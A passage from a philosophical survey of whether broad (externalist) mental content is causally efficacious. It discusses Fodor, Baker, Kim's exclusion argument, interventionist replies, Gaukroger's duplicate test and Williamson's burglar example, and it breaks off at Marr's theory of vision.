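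Others have attacked the details. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (*Analysis*, 1992) argues that Fodor interprets his condition inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation has the results he claims. Wilson objects that Fodor could exclude broad content altogether only if every statement that attributes an effect to it were a conceptual truth. Many of them plainly are not. If Stella turned on the tap because she wanted water, we could not have worked that out from the meanings of the words.

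Fodor's criterion applies to differences, so he can answer Wilson. Stella's duplicate on Twin Earth wanted twin-water and turned on her tap too, so the difference between wanting water and wanting twin-water is not responsible for any difference in what happened to the taps. But the criterion settles little by itself. Stella might have a sister who wants to stay dry and leaves the tap alone. The sisters' desires differ in broad content, this difference seems responsible for the difference in what they do, and the connection is not conceptual. Fodor would have to say that the sisters also differ internally and that the internal difference causes them to act differently. That may be true, but it is the original intuition about duplicates, to which the criterion has added nothing.

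### The quiz show

Baker's counterexample is meant to show that a difference in broad content can satisfy the criterion even between duplicates. The English word "jade" applies to two minerals that look alike, jadeite and the less valuable nephrite. In another community, the same-sounding word applies only to jadeite. Two women, one from each community, are duplicates, and each knows the word but doesn't know that there are two kinds of stone. When the English speaker thinks that a stone is jade, her belief is true if the stone is either mineral, while the other woman's corresponding belief is true only if the stone is jadeite.

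The English speaker and her duplicate each appear on a quiz show, look at a piece of nephrite and say "The stone is jade". The English speaker wins the prize and retires, while her duplicate wins nothing and goes back to her job. Their beliefs differ in content, and so do the results. But it is not a conceptual truth that a belief true of nephrite leads to a winning answer, because in most situations no prize is offered. Baker concludes that broad content passes Fodor's test.

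But it is doubtful that the contents of the beliefs made the difference. A contestant in the English-speaking studio who thought the stone was plastic, but said "The stone is jade" because she guessed the host wanted to hear it, would also have won. The host responds to the sounds she makes and to what they mean in his community. In Baker's story the contents of the women's beliefs vary with those meanings, but it is the meanings that explain the prizes.

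Baker anticipates a related objection, that the two women would fare equally well if they appeared on the same show. She imagines an international contest where translators work out what each contestant has said, so the English speaker wins and her duplicate loses even though they are on the same show. But the translators have to learn which language each woman is speaking, presumably from the flag on her desk. If somebody secretly swapped the flags, the duplicate would win instead. Gaukroger makes much the same complaint about a similar example of Burge's, in which an observer forms her beliefs by seeing where two people come from and only infers what their thoughts are about.

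Baker also suggests that an answer could win simply by being correct, whether or not anybody notices. The English speaker's answer would then win wherever she gave it. But if winning just means being correct, it is very close to a conceptual truth that a belief true of nephrite yields a winning answer about nephrite, so Fodor can use his criterion to exclude the case.

### Exchanging the rocks

Baker is more successful when she turns to planets. By Fodor's older test, two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in the same context. If we exchanged the planet and its drifting duplicate, the duplicate would go into orbit and the former planet would drift. So they have the same causal powers, and being a planet is as causally irrelevant as broad content. Baker tries two other readings of the test. One compares the effects the two things would have if they interacted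 with the same objects, and the other considers whether their effects would differ in any context at all. She finds no reading that makes being a planet causally relevant without doing the same for broad content.

She also accuses Fodor of accepting three claims that cannot all be true.

1. Things that differ in their causal powers must differ internally.
2. A planet and a rock that is not a planet differ in their causal powers.
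3. A planet and a rock that is not a planet could be exactly alike internally.

Fodor told Baker, in response to an earlier version of this objection, that he was not guilty of the inconsistency, but he did not say which claim he rejected. Baker recommends rejecting the first claim. But without it, she argues, he has no reason to insist that the causal powers of thoughts are intrinsic. He might say that psychological laws work through mechanisms in the brain, whose properties are intrinsic. She replies that the mechanism in a cash machine could equally well print slips telling a manager whom to dismiss, so a mechanism's intrinsic properties do not settle what process it carries out.

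The reply about cash machines is correct, but it concerns how we classify a process. The same rollers push out the slips whether they are money or notices of dismissal. Baker's test also misses a difference between rocks and people, since the effect follows the extrinsic property only with the rocks. When we exchange the rocks, the one that was drifting becomes the planet and takes on the elliptical motion, as we would expect if a rock's relation to the star were efficacious. When Oscar and Twin Oscar change places, each keeps the content of his thoughts, at least for a while, and the movement of his arm depends on his brain and on what is in front of him.

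Crawford agrees with Baker that some extrinsic properties affect causal powers, and with Fodor that broad content does not. For example, Earth moves in an ellipse because it is the planet of some star with a certain mass. If we replaced the sun with an exact duplicate, Earth's orbit would stay the same, so being a planet of this particular star makes no difference. Similarly, a fan asks Elvis for his autograph because she sees somebody who looks like Elvis, and she would have asked a good impersonator too. In Crawford's view, psychological laws can include a person's relation to something that looks like water, but not the relation to H2O, because people respond only to properties they can detect.

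This explains why Oscar's surroundings matter to what he does without making his duplicate's behaviour mysterious. But H2O is a kind of stuff, not an individual like Elvis, and chemists have laws about it. The comparison with the sun is therefore not enough to exclude it, and the argument has to rely on the claim about what people can detect. An externalist could also point out that Crawford has changed the subject. He has shown that the liquid in front of Oscar can matter, which nobody doubted, but has said little about what makes Oscar's belief a belief about water.

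### What would decide the matter

Externalists who appeal to planets and hearts are replying that extrinsic properties abound. Newman tries to answer this reply in the second chapter of his dissertation, and he returned to externalists' defences of their view in *The Burning Barn Fallacy in Defenses of Externalist Mental Content* (2006). His condition on efficacy gives him part of an answer, since it excludes being a mosquito bite. It may also exclude being a planet, if a rock is a planet in virtue of its speed and its distance from a star of a certain mass, because these are enough to produce its elliptical orbit. But the distance is extrinsic too. The condition can therefore exclude one extrinsic property after another without establishing that efficacious properties are always intrinsic.

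Internalists need only the narrower claim that once we fix Oscar's internal state and what is physically acting on him now, neither his history nor his community's use of words makes any further difference to how his arm moves. This would be false if even one pair of duplicates in the same room moved their arms differently only because one had grown up with H2O. Nothing known about nerves and muscles suggests that such a pair could exist, and Burge and Yablo do not claim that one does.

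They disagree with internalists about whether a property must make a difference of that kind to be efficacious. Everyday examples of higher-level causes do not settle this, because in those examples the lower-level details fix the higher-level property. Fixing every detail of a scarlet target fixes that it is red, and fixing what all the molecules in a flask are doing fixes whether the water is boiling. But broad content can vary while everything inside Oscar and acting on him stays the same. The externalist needs another property that can vary in this way and is still clearly efficacious in producing an effect that would have occurred without it. The mosquito bite, the heart and the coin have the right structure, but in each of them the extrinsic property is idle.

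## Whether the exclusion argument threatens only broad content

When Oscar has a headache, he winces. The headache does not depend on what fills the lakes, so nobody objects that it is too far away to make him wince. But if the state of his neurons is enough to make him wince, it is hard to see what the pain adds. The same reasoning applies to any narrow content distinct from the state of his neurons, so internalists cannot use it only against broad content.

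### The argument

Yablo gave the exclusion argument a compact formulation in 1992. Applied to properties, it goes roughly as follows.

1. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property is causally relevant to that effect, overdetermination aside.
2. Every physical effect has a cause whose physical properties are sufficient for it.
3. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
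4. So mental properties are not causally relevant to physical effects, such as the movement of Oscar's arm, overdetermination aside.

The first premise is the exclusion principle. The second is physical closure, also called completeness. Yablo called it physical determinism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is compatible with chance, since the physical cause need only be sufficient for the effect's objective probability. The usual evidence for closure is that whenever scientists have found the cause of a physical event, they have found a sufficient physical cause.

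The third premise is popular because creatures with very different nervous systems, such as people and octopuses, can presumably all feel pain. Nonreductive physicalists, who were Kim's target, accept it but add that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones. As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism* (2023) explains, Kim was sure that there are mental causes, so he rejected nonreductive physicalism instead of concluding that thoughts cause nothing.

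One reply to the exclusion argument is that behaviour is overdetermined. Eugene Mills, defending dualism, suggested that a mental cause and a physical cause overdetermine an action if each would have produced it without the other. Oscar's belief and his neural state seem to pass this test. Twin Oscar has the same neural state without the belief, and his arm still moves. Oscar's arm would also have moved if he had held the same belief in a slightly different neural state. But in that case the different neural state would have moved it, whereas when two gunmen fire at once, either shot would kill without anything replacing the other. Most philosophers also find it hard to believe, as Stephen Schiffer did, that every action has two sufficient causes.

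### Why externalism seems to make it worse

Kim often illustrated the argument with a diagram in which one physical event both causes the effect and guarantees the mental event. Weslake (2024) points out in *Exclusion Excluded* that almost everyone in the debate has assumed this picture, although most nonreductive physicalists hold views that conflict with it. If externalists are right, it takes both the neural state that moves Oscar's arm, N, and his history and surroundings, H, to guarantee that he believes there is water in the glass.

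This weakens a popular reply to Kim. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, Gus and his foot both hurt her. We don't think the foot excludes Gus as a cause, because it is part of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to treat mental properties similarly, by holding that the causal powers of a pain are among those of the neural state that realises it. The reply is fairly natural if nobody could be in that neural state without the pain. It is less natural for Oscar's belief, since Twin Oscar is in N and has no beliefs about water. An externalist could say that the belief's powers are among those of N and H together, but H does not seem to contribute any power to move an arm.

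However, the sharper version of the argument also threatens some kinds of narrow content. Weslake notes, following Karen Bennett, that if conceptual roles determine content, the physical state that produces an effect does not guarantee the mental state. N has its conceptual role partly because of how it would interact with other states of Oscar's brain, many of which do nothing while he reaches for the glass. If a small stroke had destroyed his ability to draw conclusions about ice, N would have had a slightly different role. His arm would still have moved in the same way, because the damaged part of his brain is as irrelevant to this movement as the lakes are.

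### Newman's condition and narrow content

Newman's condition rules out as a cause any property that something has in virtue of another property sufficient for the effect. It appears to exclude narrow content too. If Oscar's brain state has a certain narrow content in virtue of having another property, N, and N is sufficient to move his arm, then the state's having that content did not help to move it. No premise of this argument concerns anything outside Oscar.

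Newman defends internalism to preserve mental causation, so he must say that narrow content can meet his condition. The simplest way to do this is to say that C and N are the same property. Nothing has a property in virtue of having that same property, so the condition would not apply.

But internalists claim only that duplicates must share their thoughts, which allows people who are not duplicates to share them too. If Oscar loses a few brain cells overnight, he presumably still believes in the morning that water quenches thirst. If the narrow content of this belief stays the same when the neural property changes, the content is not identical to that property.

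Newman could treat N and C like scarlet and red, and say that Oscar's brain state does not have C in virtue of N because N is just one way of having C. That would protect C from exclusion, but it would also protect broad content, because an externalist can say that being in N with history H is just one way of believing that there is water in the glass. N by itself guarantees C but not the broad belief. However, the condition depends only on whether the thing has the property in virtue of something sufficient for the effect, and N together with H is sufficient. So unless narrow contents are identical to neural properties, it is hard to see how the condition could exclude broad content but not narrow content.

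Content faces a further difficulty that does not depend on exclusion. O'Brien pointed out that content cannot explain the dispositions it consists in. A dissertation, *Explaining Content* (2024), makes much the same point about views on which Oscar believes that there is beer in the fridge partly because he is disposed to go there when he wants one. The difficulty affects any account that identifies narrow content with a conceptual role, as well as accounts of broad content on which a concept is about dogs partly because people are disposed to use it when they see dogs. The dissertation's solution is a causal-historical account of content, which avoids the circularity. But this account makes content depend on the past, and a duplicate with a different past moves in the same way.

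### Kim's options

Kim recommended denying that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. On one version of this view, pain in human beings is a certain neural property, and pain in octopuses is another. The pain and the neural property then don't compete as causes, because they are the same thing. But humans and octopuses no longer share a single property of being in pain. A similar problem would arise for the three hotel guests who learned of a fire in different ways. If their beliefs were three different neural properties, we could no longer say that the same belief caused all three to head for the stairs.

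Kim also proposed functional reduction, in which we define a property by what it does, discover what does that in a given creature, and explain how. Biologists, for example, defined a gene as whatever passes on inherited characteristics, found that stretches of DNA do this, and worked out how. There is then no further question of whether genes have effects beyond those of the DNA. Kim thought that beliefs and desires could be reduced in this way but that the felt quality of experience could not, and he was prepared to accept that such qualities might have no effects. His proposal is therefore least helpful to internalists who think that experience gives thoughts their narrow content.

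Functional reduction also helps externalists less than it first appears to. We could define a belief about water partly by what normally causes it and what it normally leads people to obtain. N would then play that role in Oscar and a different role in Twin Oscar. Oscar's belief would be N, so it could move his arm. But all its causal powers would come from N, which Twin Oscar also has, so the belief would not cause anything in virtue of being about water.

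John Heil and David Robb identify mental properties with physical ones while still allowing different creatures to share a single kind of pain. They distinguish between a type, which many creatures can share, and a trope, which is one creature's particular instance of a property. Oscar's pain is a single trope that belongs to both a mental and a physical type, and this trope makes him wince. Critics reply that we can still ask whether it does so because it is mental or because it is physical, just as Davidson's critics asked about events.

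### Biology and geology

An earthquake brings down a chimney. Rocks can move in many ways that all count as earthquakes, so being an earthquake is presumably distinct from the exact physical properties of the rocks that moved. The exclusion principle then implies that the event's being an earthquake had nothing to do with the chimney's fall. Burge, Fodor and Baker think an argument that would leave geology and biology without causes should not worry us about minds.

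Louise Antony replies that the efficacy of such properties can be questioned. Kim, who asked how mental properties can be causes, not whether they are, also tried to limit the argument's scope. He argued that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can do, so the particles' properties do not exclude its mass as a cause. On his view, the argument applies only when two properties of the same thing compete as causes, such as Oscar's pain and his neural state.

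This answer works for the mass of a table, but not for earthquakes. Being an earthquake and being an exact pattern of moving rock are both properties of the same event, and only the second seems necessary to explain exactly what happened to the chimney. Weslake thinks that the problem spreads through the sciences. If physical properties exclude biological properties as causes, and biological properties exclude those that neuroscientists study, then the arrangement of Oscar's particles would also exclude N, which internalists had appealed to as the real cause of his movement. Ned Block has asked what would happen if there were no lowest level of particles, in which case it would seem that no property at any level has causal powers.

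Holubenko argues that none of Block's objections resolves the contradiction that Kim found in nonreductive physicalism. That could be true even if the exclusion argument proves too much, since we cannot tell from an absurd conclusion which premise is false. Finding the false premise requires some account of what causes are.

### Changing Oscar's belief

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, divides recent accounts of causation into two groups. On causal process theories, a cause is linked to its effect by something like a moving billiard ball or a signal in a nerve. On difference-making theories, a cause makes a difference to whether or how the effect happens. The exclusion argument is more tempting on the first kind of theory, because once nerve signals have made the muscles move, nothing else is needed to move them.

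Woodward's own theory, interventionism, is of the second kind. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. An intervention on something is an outside change that overrides its usual causes and affects the result only through it. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring on a storm, so the barometer does not cause storms.

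We can test in two ways whether Oscar's belief makes a difference to how his arm moves. First, we keep his brain as it is and change his history and surroundings, so that he grew up with XYZ. He no longer believes that there is water in the glass, but his arm moves exactly as before, so the belief makes no difference. Second, we keep his history the same and change his belief in the ordinary way, perhaps by telling him that somebody has filled the glass with vinegar. He now keeps his arm still, so the belief plainly does make a difference.

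Weslake argues that for an interventionist the second test is enough. Interventionists represent causal relations with models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. To show that something is a cause, we need only one accurate model in which changing it changes the effect. Changing Oscar's belief has no effect on his arm in a model that includes his neural state, but it does in a model that includes his surroundings instead. According to Weslake, interventionists can therefore accept that broad content is a cause and reject the exclusion principle.

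### Baumgartner's objection

Michael Baumgartner thinks the second test breaks the interventionists' own rules. Any ordinary change to what Oscar believes also changes his neurons, and his neurons affect his arm, so the change does not affect his arm through his belief alone. The objection applies equally to pains and to narrow content. If it succeeds, no property that supervenes on a physical cause can share that cause's effects.

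Woodward replied that when we test whether one variable is a cause, we should not have to hold a second variable fixed if the first cannot change without it. For example, nobody tests whether smoking causes cancer by changing whether people smoke while holding fixed how many cigarettes they smoke. Any property is related in this way to countless others, so if we had to hold all of them fixed, nothing would count as a cause. Weslake revises the definition of an intervention accordingly, so that an intervention has to avoid only the other causes in its own model. Two variables can appear in the same model only if we could in principle set each independently.

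This reply does not make every supervening property a cause, because we still have to check that changing the property changes the effect. But narrow content now has a good chance of passing that test. If N guarantees the narrow content, the two cannot appear in the same model, so we do not have to hold N fixed when we change what Oscar thinks.

Broad content is not protected in the same way. Twin Earth shows that Oscar's neural state could stay the same while his belief changed, so both can appear in one model, and in that model the belief has no effect. The belief is then like pain as a dualist sees it, which could vary while the brain stayed the same. An externalist has to leave the neural state out of the model and rely on the second test. Interventionists allow this, but one may wonder whether she has found a cause or only left out a competing one.

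### When the mental property excludes the neural one

According to the exclusion principle, a higher-level property cannot cause an effect if it supervenes on a physical property that is sufficient for that effect. In *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* (2009), Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that whether this principle is true depends on the facts of the case.

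On their account, a cause has to make a difference, so the effect must occur if the cause is present and not occur if it is absent. Oscar's headache satisfies both conditions, but his exact neural state may fail the second, since he would probably still have winced if his neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern. In that case the headache causes the wince and excludes the exact neural state as a cause. If the slightest change in the pattern would have prevented the wince, the exact state would make a difference too. This is close to Yablo's proportionality, and it suits narrow content well if the same content could survive small changes to the brain.

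Broad content may also pass the counterfactual test. If Oscar had not believed that there was water in the glass, it would most likely have been because he had noticed that the glass was empty, and he would not have reached for it. He would also have lacked the belief if he had lived on Twin Earth, but that possibility is much more remote, so it does not affect the result.

Burge's arthritis patient is a harder case. Suppose that, years before he learned the word "arthritis", a committee of doctors came within one vote of extending it to ailments like the one in his thigh. Then perhaps the easiest way for him to have lacked his belief about arthritis would have been for one doctor to vote differently. He would still have called his doctor, so by this test his belief made no difference. If the vote had not been close, the same belief might have passed the test. It is hard to accept that whether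 his belief caused the call depends on the margin of a vote by a committee he had never heard of. The vote could not have changed any narrow content, so internalists avoid this problem. A defender of the test could reply that we should ignore alternatives like a different vote when asking about someone's actions, but she would need a reason that did not assume that broad content is a cause.

### Calculators, matches and minds

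Philosophers who think of the mind as a computer have a particular reason to worry that content has no causal role, since on the standard view a computer responds only to the form of its symbols. Figdor calls it "a truth universally acknowledged" that broad content cannot be efficacious in such a mind.

Michael Rescorla rejects the standard view. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), he uses interventionism to argue that content can be causally relevant to a computation, and he denies that digital computation is merely manipulating symbols according to their form. In the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*, he calls the idea that computers are sensitive only to form an "ungrounded philosophical dogma". *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018) extends the approach to psychology. Psychologists explain what people perceive and do by specifying how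 it would have differed if something had altered their mental states. Some of Rescorla's examples come from Bayesian theories of perception, which treat seeing as estimating what is probably out there. He takes the success of such theories as evidence that people really have states that represent the world.

But Rescorla also noticed a problem for interventionists, which Weslake develops. A pocket calculator's states mean numbers because of how people interpret them, and these meanings do not cause the digits on its display. Yet the meanings pass the same test as Oscar's belief. If we keep the interpretation fixed and change the calculator's physical state so that it means a different number, different digits may appear. Weslake compares this with a match that lights in air, where the presence of air passes the test and we readily call it a cause. The table shows that the three cases have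 the same structure.

| Possible cause | Same local state, different surroundings | Different local state, same surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar's belief about water | Same brain, different history: his arm still moves | Different brain state, same history: his arm may stay still |
| What the calculator's states mean | Same circuits, different interpretation: the same digits appear | Different physical state, same interpretation: different digits may appear |
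| Air around the match | Same oxygen, other gases removed: the match still lights | Oxygen removed, other gases left: the match does not light |

Weslake concludes that interventionists need to explain why minds are more like matches than like calculators. One difference is that a calculator's states have meaning only because people have assigned it to them, whereas Oscar's states have meaning without anyone interpreting them. This may explain why we are reluctant to say that the meanings of the calculator's states have effects. But Oscar's childhood contact with H2O seems to contribute no more to the movement of his arm than an accountant's interpretation of the display contributes to the digits.

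Even the comparison with the match supports less than externalists want. Air helps the match light because it contains oxygen, and the nitrogen contributes nothing. If Oscar's belief is a cause in the same way, his neural state is like the oxygen and his connection with H2O is like the nitrogen. We could then truly say that he reached for the glass because he believed it contained water rather than vinegar, but not that he reached for it because his belief was about water rather than twin-water.

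*From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) resists the standard view in another way. It accepts that a computation may be insensitive to content but denies that this makes content causally irrelevant. The argument starts from the fact that one physical state can realise more than one formal system. Suppose a device gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the device computes "and". If high voltage means "false", the same device computes "or", since its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Physics alone does not seem to settle which function the device computes, and perhaps content can help to settle it.

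In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers another argument about a device that could count as either kind of gate. She argues that how the device reacts to its inputs depends on its internal organisation, and that the outside facts that affect it concern voltages, not what represents what, so content is again only a gloss. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) replies to Egan more generally that content is genuinely explanatory in some parts of neuroscience.

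Egan seems right about the voltages, which would be the same whichever way we read them. Content could still help explain why the device answered "true", since on the other reading the same high voltage would mean "false". But that already describes the effect partly by its meaning, whereas Oscar's arm rises by the same amount whatever his brain is computing.

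## Whether duplicates behave alike and what psychology explains

Both sides have mostly assumed that Oscar and Twin Oscar move their arms in the same way. But psychologists seldom explain arm movements as such. They explain what people do, and it is less obvious that the two men do the same thing. This matters because Gaukroger's test counts against broad content only if behaviour never changes when only a person's extrinsic properties change. Externalists can reply that it sometimes does, and Gaukroger considers four versions of this reply.

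### What each man gets to drink

Christopher Peacocke pointed out in 1981 that Oscar drinks water while Twin Oscar drinks XYZ, so on one natural description they behave differently. Gaukroger accepts the description but denies that content causes the difference, since each man would drink what was in front of him if they swapped places. If Twin Oscar were paralysed, he would also behave differently from Oscar, but nobody would attribute that to the content of his thoughts.

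*Must Psychology Be Individualistic* makes the same point with an example about machines. A company builds two identical answering machines. One goes to a single person, and its message begins "I love you". The other goes to the Isle of View Hotel, and its message begins with the hotel's name, which sounds the same. A linguist would count these as different messages, but nothing inside the machines accounts for the difference. Similarly, we can agree with Peacocke that the two men behave differently without concluding that their thoughts have different causal powers. An externalist would also have to show that the men's different thoughts explain the difference in behavior better than their different surroundings do.

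Peacocke later offered a better case, which Botterill and Carruthers discuss. A woman wants to draw your attention to a man in the garden, so she points at him. Her hand moves towards the man, which happens to be north. Her desire explains only why it moves towards him, since she would have pointed west if he had been standing to the west. Peacocke concludes that we need broad content to explain movements that we describe by their relation to things in the world.

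Botterill and Carruthers answer that narrow content and a fact about the surroundings together explain the woman's pointing equally well. She has an experience of a man in a certain direction, she wants to draw attention to the man she seems to see, and a real man is causing the experience. If he had been standing to the west, she would have seemed to see him there and would have pointed west. The same explanation works if the man's identical twin is in the garden instead. If she is hallucinating, we need only leave out the real man. They add that Peacocke's "if" statements don't identify a cause. When a wave destroys a sandcastle, it may be true that the castle would have survived if there had been no surf, but only because there would have been no wave.

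Burge imagines Oscar and Twin Oscar on a spaceship between Earth and Twin Earth, with equal amounts of H2O and XYZ on board. Chloe, who serves the drinks, has followed both men's lives. Although the men are in the same place, she brings Oscar H2O when he asks for "water" and brings Twin Oscar XYZ when he makes the same sounds.

Gaukroger replies that the men are not in the same setting, because Chloe has different beliefs about them. Burge's argument works only if the content of the men's thoughts caused those beliefs. But Chloe observed only where the men lived and inferred from that what they were thinking about. If they changed seats while she was fetching the drinks, each would get the other's drink. Gaukroger also imagines that Chloe is prejudiced against people from Twin Earth and punches Twin Oscar when he asks for a drink. Gaukroger thinks it would be absurd to conclude that thoughts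 about XYZ have the power to get people punched.

This reply is weakest on the punch, since a foreign accent can get somebody punched. But a bigot hears the accent, whereas Chloe does not detect what Twin Oscar is thinking about. Twin Oscar's upbringing both gave his thoughts their content and led to her belief about him, much as a fall in air pressure leads to both a low barometer reading and a storm.

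### Missing cats and mistaken drinks

Gareth Evans described two men who are alike inside and have each lost a cat. Each thinks "my cat is in this room" and searches the room he is in. To predict where each man will look, we need to know which room his thought is about. Swapping the men does not help, because each man's thought would then be about the room he had moved to.

Gaukroger grants that her test does not apply to content that changes instantly with a person's location. But the usual arguments for externalism concern content that depends on history, and Oscar takes his history with him when he moves, so the test still applies to him. She adds that we must already know which room a man is in to know which room his thought is about, so knowing the content gives us no further help in predicting where he will look.

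This is a fair answer for thoughts about water, but some externalists care a great deal about thoughts about particular things one perceives. Evans and John McDowell held that such a thought depends on the thing it is about. On their view, somebody who hallucinates a cat cannot think "that cat is dangerous", although it seems to him that he does.

Botterill and Carruthers argue against this view by comparing two men who are internally alike. One sees a cat, thinks "that cat is dangerous" and kicks out at it. The other is hallucinating and kicks out in the same way. His kick is not a reflex, so some thought must explain it. Supporters of Evans and McDowell usually say that he acts on a more general belief, such as that there is a dangerous cat in front of him. But the only thing he consciously seemed to think was "that cat is dangerous". If an unconscious general belief is enough to explain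 his kick, it should be enough to explain the other man's, and then it seems that conscious thoughts about particular things never cause anyone to act. An externalist could insist that the two kicks have different causes, but it would be a strange coincidence if different causes kept producing exactly the same movements.

Fred Adams accepts that Oscar's and Twin Oscar's bodies move alike, but he counts intentions as part of behaviour. If somebody secretly took Oscar to Twin Earth, he would intend to drink water but drink XYZ by mistake. Twin Oscar, in the same setting, would drink what he intended to, so on this view their behaviour would differ.

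Gaukroger objects that this assumes intentions have broad content. An internalist will say that both men intend the same thing, so we would have to settle that question before we could use the test to decide who is right. She also doubts that Oscar's drinking would be unintentional. Suppose Dora drinks a glass of water without knowing that it contains poison. It would be odd to deny that she drank the water intentionally, and just as odd to say that she intentionally drank poisoned water. Whether we call her action intentional depends on how we describe it.

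Adams may still be right that common sense distinguishes what the two men do, but that would not make broad content a cause. If Oscar's intention is part of his behaviour, its content makes that behaviour different without causing the rest of it, just as a silver handle makes a knife different without producing the blade.

### Predicting what somebody will do

Gaukroger also argues that broad content does not help predict behaviour. Suppose you are watching one of the two men and do not know which. If you know only what he is like inside, you can predict that he will drink whatever watery liquid is around. If you also know that he is on Earth, you can predict that he will drink H2O. Learning where he grew up would not help, and it could mislead you. If you knew that he grew up on Twin Earth but not that he had moved, you would wrongly expect him to drink XYZ.

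*Must Psychology Be Individualistic* discusses an example of Brian Loar's that supports her view. In it, we find a diary that says "No swimming today; the water is too rough", and we don't know whether the diarist lived on Earth or Twin Earth. We still fully understand why the diarist did not swim, and learning the chemical formula of the liquid would not improve our explanation.

Gaukroger thinks that broad content is an even worse guide to behaviour when people only partly understand a concept, as Burge's patient does, because people with a pain in the thigh do not usually ask for arthritis medicine. This argument is less convincing. Somebody who ascribes broad content to the patient will say that he believes he has arthritis, and so will expect him to ask for arthritis medicine.

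Comparing broad content with full knowledge of a person's insides is also somewhat artificial, since nobody has such knowledge. We expect Oscar to go to the sink because he told us he wants water. Ordinary reports of what people want may therefore be our best guide to what they will do, even if they would be redundant for somebody who knew everything about Oscar's brain and his kitchen. Internalists can say that such reports are useful because we can infer from them roughly what Oscar is like inside. This is plausible, since the reports would be just as useful to somebody who was wrong about the chemistry of water.

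If externalists are right, we need to know a person's history, as well as his internal state and present setting, to know whether he has got what he wanted. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar are both on Twin Earth, and each asks for "water" and drinks a glass of XYZ. On this view, Twin Oscar has got what he wanted and Oscar has not. But neither man notices any difference, so this will not affect what they do next.

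The test may seem bound to favour internalists, because it ignores what the two men's actions are directed at and so counts their behaviour as the same. Gaukroger accepts that there is no single correct way to classify behaviour. If one person's vote happens to bring down a prime minister, we may want to say that the voter decided an election, not merely that they voted, although they would have had the same thoughts if the result had not been close.

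Internalists can describe behaviour by what people are trying to do, and not just as bodily movement. Botterill and Carruthers point out that we can distinguish knights searching for the Grail from people hunting the Loch Ness monster in this way, even if neither exists. They also think that classifying behaviour broadly has an odd consequence. If water in Australia had turned out to be chemically different from water in England, a woman reaching for a glass of water in Sydney would have been doing a different kind of thing from a woman reaching for one in London, even before anybody knew. An externalist can avoid this by saying that the word "water" would have applied to both liquids, as "jade" applies to two minerals.

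The test therefore does not require us to say that Oscar and Twin Oscar do the same thing. If they do different things, we can ask whether the difference would go with them if they changed places. The difference in what they drink would not go with them, whereas a difference in what they intend would, but only someone who already thinks that intentions have broad content will believe that their intentions differ.

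### The burglar and the diamond

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defends explanations that mention what people know, even though knowledge is extrinsic. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he had a true belief that there was one would be a worse explanation. He might have believed it because somebody had told him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed, and then he would probably have looked there, found nothing and left.

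Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, discuss Williamson's claim that, in a significant range of cases, a person's action correlates more highly with knowing something than with believing it truly but not knowing it. Suppose that, of 100 burglars who know a house contains a diamond, 80 search all night, while only 40 of 100 who believe this truly but don't know it do so. Finding out which burglars know would then help us predict who will still be in the house at dawn.

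Gaukroger credits Molyneux's *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality* (2007) with the obvious objection that the two burglars differ internally. One believes the diamond is under the bed and the other does not, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

We can change the example to remove this difference. Suppose two burglars receive letters with identical wording, saying there is a diamond somewhere in the house. The first burglar's letter was written by a maid who has seen the diamond, and the second's by a prankster who has never been in the house but happened to be right. Only the first burglar knows there is a diamond, but we would expect both to search for equally long. Finding evidence of the prank would change how long the second burglar searches, but it would do so by changing what is in his head.

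Williamson can reply that knowledge is a good sign that no such evidence is waiting to be found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks broad states help us understand how people's present states of mind are connected with what they do later, after interacting with their surroundings. This seems right, and it qualifies what Gaukroger says about prediction. To predict the burglar's behavior as well without mentioning knowledge, we would need to know everything he might come across before dawn, not just what is in front of him now. But this makes knowledge a convenient summary of many facts, and the maid's honesty does not itself keep the burglar searching.

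Williamson also argues that neither knowledge nor belief is a combination of an internal condition and an external one. His example involves schmigers, animals that look just like tigers. Somebody has met striped animals in the mountains and in the jungle. He remembers only some of these encounters, and he thinks that the animals in them growl.

| Case | Where the tigers live | Where the schmigers live | Which encounters he remembers | What he believes |
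|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mountains | Jungle | Those in the mountains | Tigers growl |
| B | Jungle | Mountains | Those in the jungle | Tigers growl |
| C | Jungle | Mountains | Those in the mountains | Schmigers growl |

He is the same inside in A and C, and his surroundings are the same in B and C. If believing that tigers growl were just a matter of meeting an internal condition and an external one, he would meet both in C, the internal one because he meets it in A and the external one because he meets it in B. So in C he would believe that tigers growl, but he does not.

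Magnus and Cohen reply that the two conditions need not be independent. On the theories they have in mind, somebody believes that tigers growl if the same representation in his head both plays the role of a belief and means that tigers growl. Similarly, owning a car that is both red and fast is more than owning a red car and a fast car, since these might be two different cars. In C the representation comes from encounters with schmigers, so it does not mean that tigers growl. But it is still an internal state and could still cause his behaviour.

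Even if Williamson were wrong about this, knowledge might still matter to explanation. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* argues that knowing and remembering are combinations of internal and external conditions, but that they nevertheless have distinctive roles in causal explanations of behaviour. (The paper, *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009), is a reply to Williamson.)

### Marr's theory of vision

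Thought experiments about burglars do not show how psychologists actually classify mental states. Philosophers have argued about this question mostly by discussing the theory in David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Francescotti lists Patricia Kitcher, Robert Van Gulick and Burge among the philosophers who consider Marr's theory a prime example of a respectable psychological theory.

Marr wanted to explain how we get from the flat images on our retinas to the shapes of the things around us. He thought a complete explanation should describe the visual system at three levels: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the nerve cells that carry out the procedure.

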